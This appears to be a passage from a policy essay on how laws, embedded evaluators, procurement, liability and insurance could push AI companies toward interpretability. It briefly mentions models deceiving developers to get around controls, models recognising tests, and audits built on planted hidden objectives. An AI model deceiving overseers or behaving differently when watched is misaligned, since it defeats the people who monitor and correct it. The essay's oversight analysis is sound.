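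The law also excludes some leading models because it covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, so SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish reports on them. The reference model is exactly at the threshold. As algorithms improve, laws based on training compute will miss increasingly capable models unless legislators keep lowering the threshold.

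Another part of SB 53 may discourage companies from looking for deception in their models. Developers have to report certain critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company with better monitors will find more of these incidents and have to report them. Legislators could reduce this problem by penalising companies that fail to look and treating prompt reports leniently.

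The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of such models can comply. Developers who sign it promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The examples given for this commitment include benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and none of the listed methods depends on reading activations.

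After release, signatories give independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That measure does not list activations either. It protects evaluators from retaliation, and companies normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The term "state-of-the-art" allows the standard to rise over time. If most leading laboratories began examining activations before releasing a model, regulators could argue that an evaluation without this step was out of date. The AI Act also lets the Commission request access to a model, including the source code, to conduct its own evaluation. A company could therefore have to give the Commission access to its model even if it had no duty to study the model's internals itself.

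The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. It also explains that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, far more than the direct cost of any method in the reference case except a weight-sparse model. Fines that large are enough to change a company's choice, but so far they don't enforce any clear duty to use interpretability.

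### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies decide what goes into their published reports, and outside testers have often seen only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Both problems are reasons to give outsiders access during training, and the second is also a reason to let them look at activations.

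In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work with this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

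METR's first results show both the value of access and its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Detailed findings about a model's internals could be just as sensitive. If so, the features and circuits behind a conclusion might never become public, and readers would have to trust the evaluator.

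OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a particular task:

- Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitors.
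- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert controls and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot as a useful voluntary step. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. If so, Goodfire's assignment, which goes furthest into the models' internals, is the least like an independent inspection.

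Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but it can say whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

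Transluce accepts no payment for this work, and OpenAI covers only compute, equipment and office space, so Transluce's donors are in effect paying for part of OpenAI's safety checks. The sums are small, since a team of six working for four months would cost $600,000 at $300,000 per person per year. But if donors pay, the number of inspections depends on how much they give rather than on how many models the companies train. A levy on frontier developers, collected by a public body that chooses the evaluators, would avoid that limit without making evaluators dependent on the company they inspect.

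Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check, since Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has no legal powers, unlike the supervisors working inside banks to whom Amodei had compared it. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Law could fix the problem of authority more easily than the shortage of staff. After the Hugging Face breach, METR could not run the main model involved. A law could require companies to keep every internally used model for five years, so that evaluators could examine its activations after an incident, even with methods developed after its training. Storing the reference model's weights for that long would cost only about $720 per version, plus the cost of keeping them secure.

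### Requiring a method or requiring a result

A legislator who wants more than access could require companies to use a particular interpretability method. A company could satisfy such a rule while spending very little, even though the rule is easy to write and seems easy to check. Suppose a law required a sparse autoencoder on every layer of a frontier model. A company could comply by training autoencoders with 16,000 features each on 200 million tokens. For the reference model, this takes about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, or 100 H100 hours, and costs $300. Autoencoders with 100 million features each would also comply, but would cost $32 million.

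A company may also be able to meet a legal quality standard with a poor dictionary. If a law required a dictionary to explain 99% of the variation in the activations, Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B would pass, even though it misses a third of the variation outside one dominant direction. A minimum number of features would not work much better, because the company could fill the list with dead or duplicate ones.

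A method named in a law can also become outdated while the law stays in force. Sparse autoencoders looked like the obvious choice in mid-2024, before Google DeepMind made them a lower priority and evidence emerged in favor of reading neurons directly. If a law had required them in 2024, companies might now have to spend millions on a tool their own researchers no longer prefer.

A regulator could instead require a result, by commissioning copies of a model with hidden problems, such as a secret objective, and requiring the company's auditors to find most of them. Training each copy on 100 million extra tokens would cost about $300 in the reference case, so 20 copies would cost about $6,000 in compute, though designing convincing problems would cost far more in staff time. If the pass mark were 16 out of 20, auditors who can find 90% of such problems would pass about 96% of the time, and auditors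 who can find 60% would pass about 5% of the time.

If the rules required companies to pass a test, companies could choose the cheapest method that worked, which might not be interpretability, and change it whenever a better one appeared. The failure of the chat-only team in Anthropic's 2025 audit exercise suggests that a hard enough test would push companies towards examining a model's internals or training data. But if ordinary behavioural testing were enough to pass, there would be no reason to make companies pay for dictionaries as well.

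Requirements for results have their own weaknesses. Companies may get good at finding the kinds of problems regulators plant without getting better at finding real ones, so regulators have to keep inventing new kinds and keep them secret. Real deception may also be harder to detect than a flaw somebody added in a short training run. If no company can pass, regulators have to ban every new model or lower the pass mark.

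The EU code's section on protecting models from theft lists specific security measures. A company may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to regulators. An interpretability rule could similarly name probes and saved checkpoints as the default and accept any alternative that did at least as well on the planted problems. The regulator would need public money to pay for staff who could judge whether an alternative met that standard.

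### Purchasing rules, liability and insurance

Government purchasing can make interpretability more profitable for companies without requiring them to use it. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If half of such a contract were profit, losing it would cost a company up to $100 million. Avoiding that loss would justify spending $32 million on dictionaries for every layer, but not adopting an architecture that costs $290 million including the lost lead.

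The government has a reason to use this power. The Action Plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, warns that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. But an executive order from the same month, which sets federal purchasing rules on ideological bias in language models, mostly avoids model internals. It lets sellers comply by disclosing documents such as evaluation results and the standing instructions they give their models, and tells agencies to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

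Purchasing rules fail when the buyer needs the product more than the seller needs the contract. A military agency that depends on one model will be tempted to exempt it from the rules, and a company with plenty of private customers can decline to bid.

Liability gives a company a reason to count harm to others when it decides whether to adopt interpretability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. The company then has to rebut the presumption, and a good account of what its model was doing could help. But the directive covers harm to individuals, so it would do little about a breach of another company's computers.

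Better monitoring can also increase a company's legal risk. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their complaint cites hundreds of messages that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. A company that runs a probe and ignores its warnings may look worse in court than one that never ran it. Courts or legislators could reduce this incentive to avoid monitoring by treating the failure to monitor reasonably as negligence.

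Insurers could in principle lower a company's premium by as much as interpretability lowers the expected cost of accidents, but they would have difficulty measuring that reduction. If six companies each have a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, insurers will see one about every eight years, far too rarely to learn which methods help.

Early AI insurance policies therefore rely on measurements of performance. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses each tool before insuring it. Other insurers are withdrawing, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI. If most policies exclude such harm, companies will still want to avoid accidents, but no insurer will check how they do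 so.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A shared rule can address the delay because a company doesn't fall behind competitors that also have to wait. In the earlier two-company example, each company gained $180 million by skipping the architecture, whatever the other did. An expected penalty above that amount would make adoption the better choice for both. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company would have to commit more than 180 violations for its penalties to exceed that gain. A $1.5 billion fine under the AI Act would be enough if the chance of being caught were above 12%.

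Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, made an early case for government action. It suggested that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were more responsible. Amodei thought the field was too immature for governments to mandate interpretability itself. The essay also supported export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead over China, so that they could use part of that lead to make interpretability work.

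Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes much further. Its proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Training the cross-layer transcoder for the reference case takes about six weeks on about 1,200 GPUs, so a company could finish it within the waiting period. If every laboratory had to wait, making the next project depend on the results would add no further delay.

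The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is the closest thing to a shared commitment in the US. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them agreed to hire auditors by December 31. It puts the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

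The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That may be enough to make companies accept an auditor who costs a few million dollars, but it is unlikely to make them accept a five-week delay that costs a quarter of a billion, particularly if each suspects that the others won't accept one.

### Foreign rivals and open-weight models

A national rule does not bind foreign competitors, which weakens the argument for a shared rule but does not necessarily defeat it. Suppose the two companies in the example both adopt the architecture and a foreign competitor does not. Each company gains $170 million before counting any business it loses to the outsider. If being five weeks late puts $250 million at risk, the rule still benefits both companies as long as the outsider takes less than 68% of that amount.

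The size of the lead matters more. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones. With algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year, a laboratory with a six-month lead could accept a design that needed 2.4 times as much compute before it lost the lead. With a three-month lead, the limit would be about 1.6 times as much. Either lead would allow a design that needed 20% more compute, but no plausible lead would offset the hundredfold increase that weight-sparse models require.

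This arithmetic assumes that a country can use its whole lead for interpretability. A government that also wants the lead for military reasons may be unwilling to give up any of it. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but chip companies would lose sales, and Chinese developers could have more reason to improve their algorithms and build their own chips.

Governments can regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a covered model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way, because a regulator can fine the developer or block official sales but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

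Open weights also make some public spending more effective. Anyone can train a dictionary for Kimi K3, publish it and let others check the results, so the public pays only once. With a closed model, the company has to do the work itself or give access to someone who can. A government could fund the study of open models directly and reserve its legal powers for closed ones.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

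David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable for interpretability because much of the cost does not depend on a company's sales. A monitor for one behaviour and a cross-layer transcoder together cost about $17 million, which is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 17% for a start-up with $100 million.

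Anthropic would have a particular advantage under a rule that named interpretability methods. It has one of the field's largest research teams and is an investor in Goodfire, which sells the tools. Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay that Anthropic intended to use interpretability for commercial advantage. Such a rule could still be good for the public, since companies often support good rules that suit them. But Anthropic's advantage is a good reason to have someone without a stake in the methods design the tests, and to limit expensive duties to companies with large revenues. SB 53 already reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

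Critics who want stronger regulation distrust the companies' proposals for a different reason. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden a significant part of state law, so Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. A weak federal law could therefore put less pressure on companies than the state laws it replaced.

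Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had made several commercially costly decisions for safety in the past year, including support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. The delay shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes postpone a product for safety, although Amodei did not say that the purpose was to make the model easier to interpret. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.
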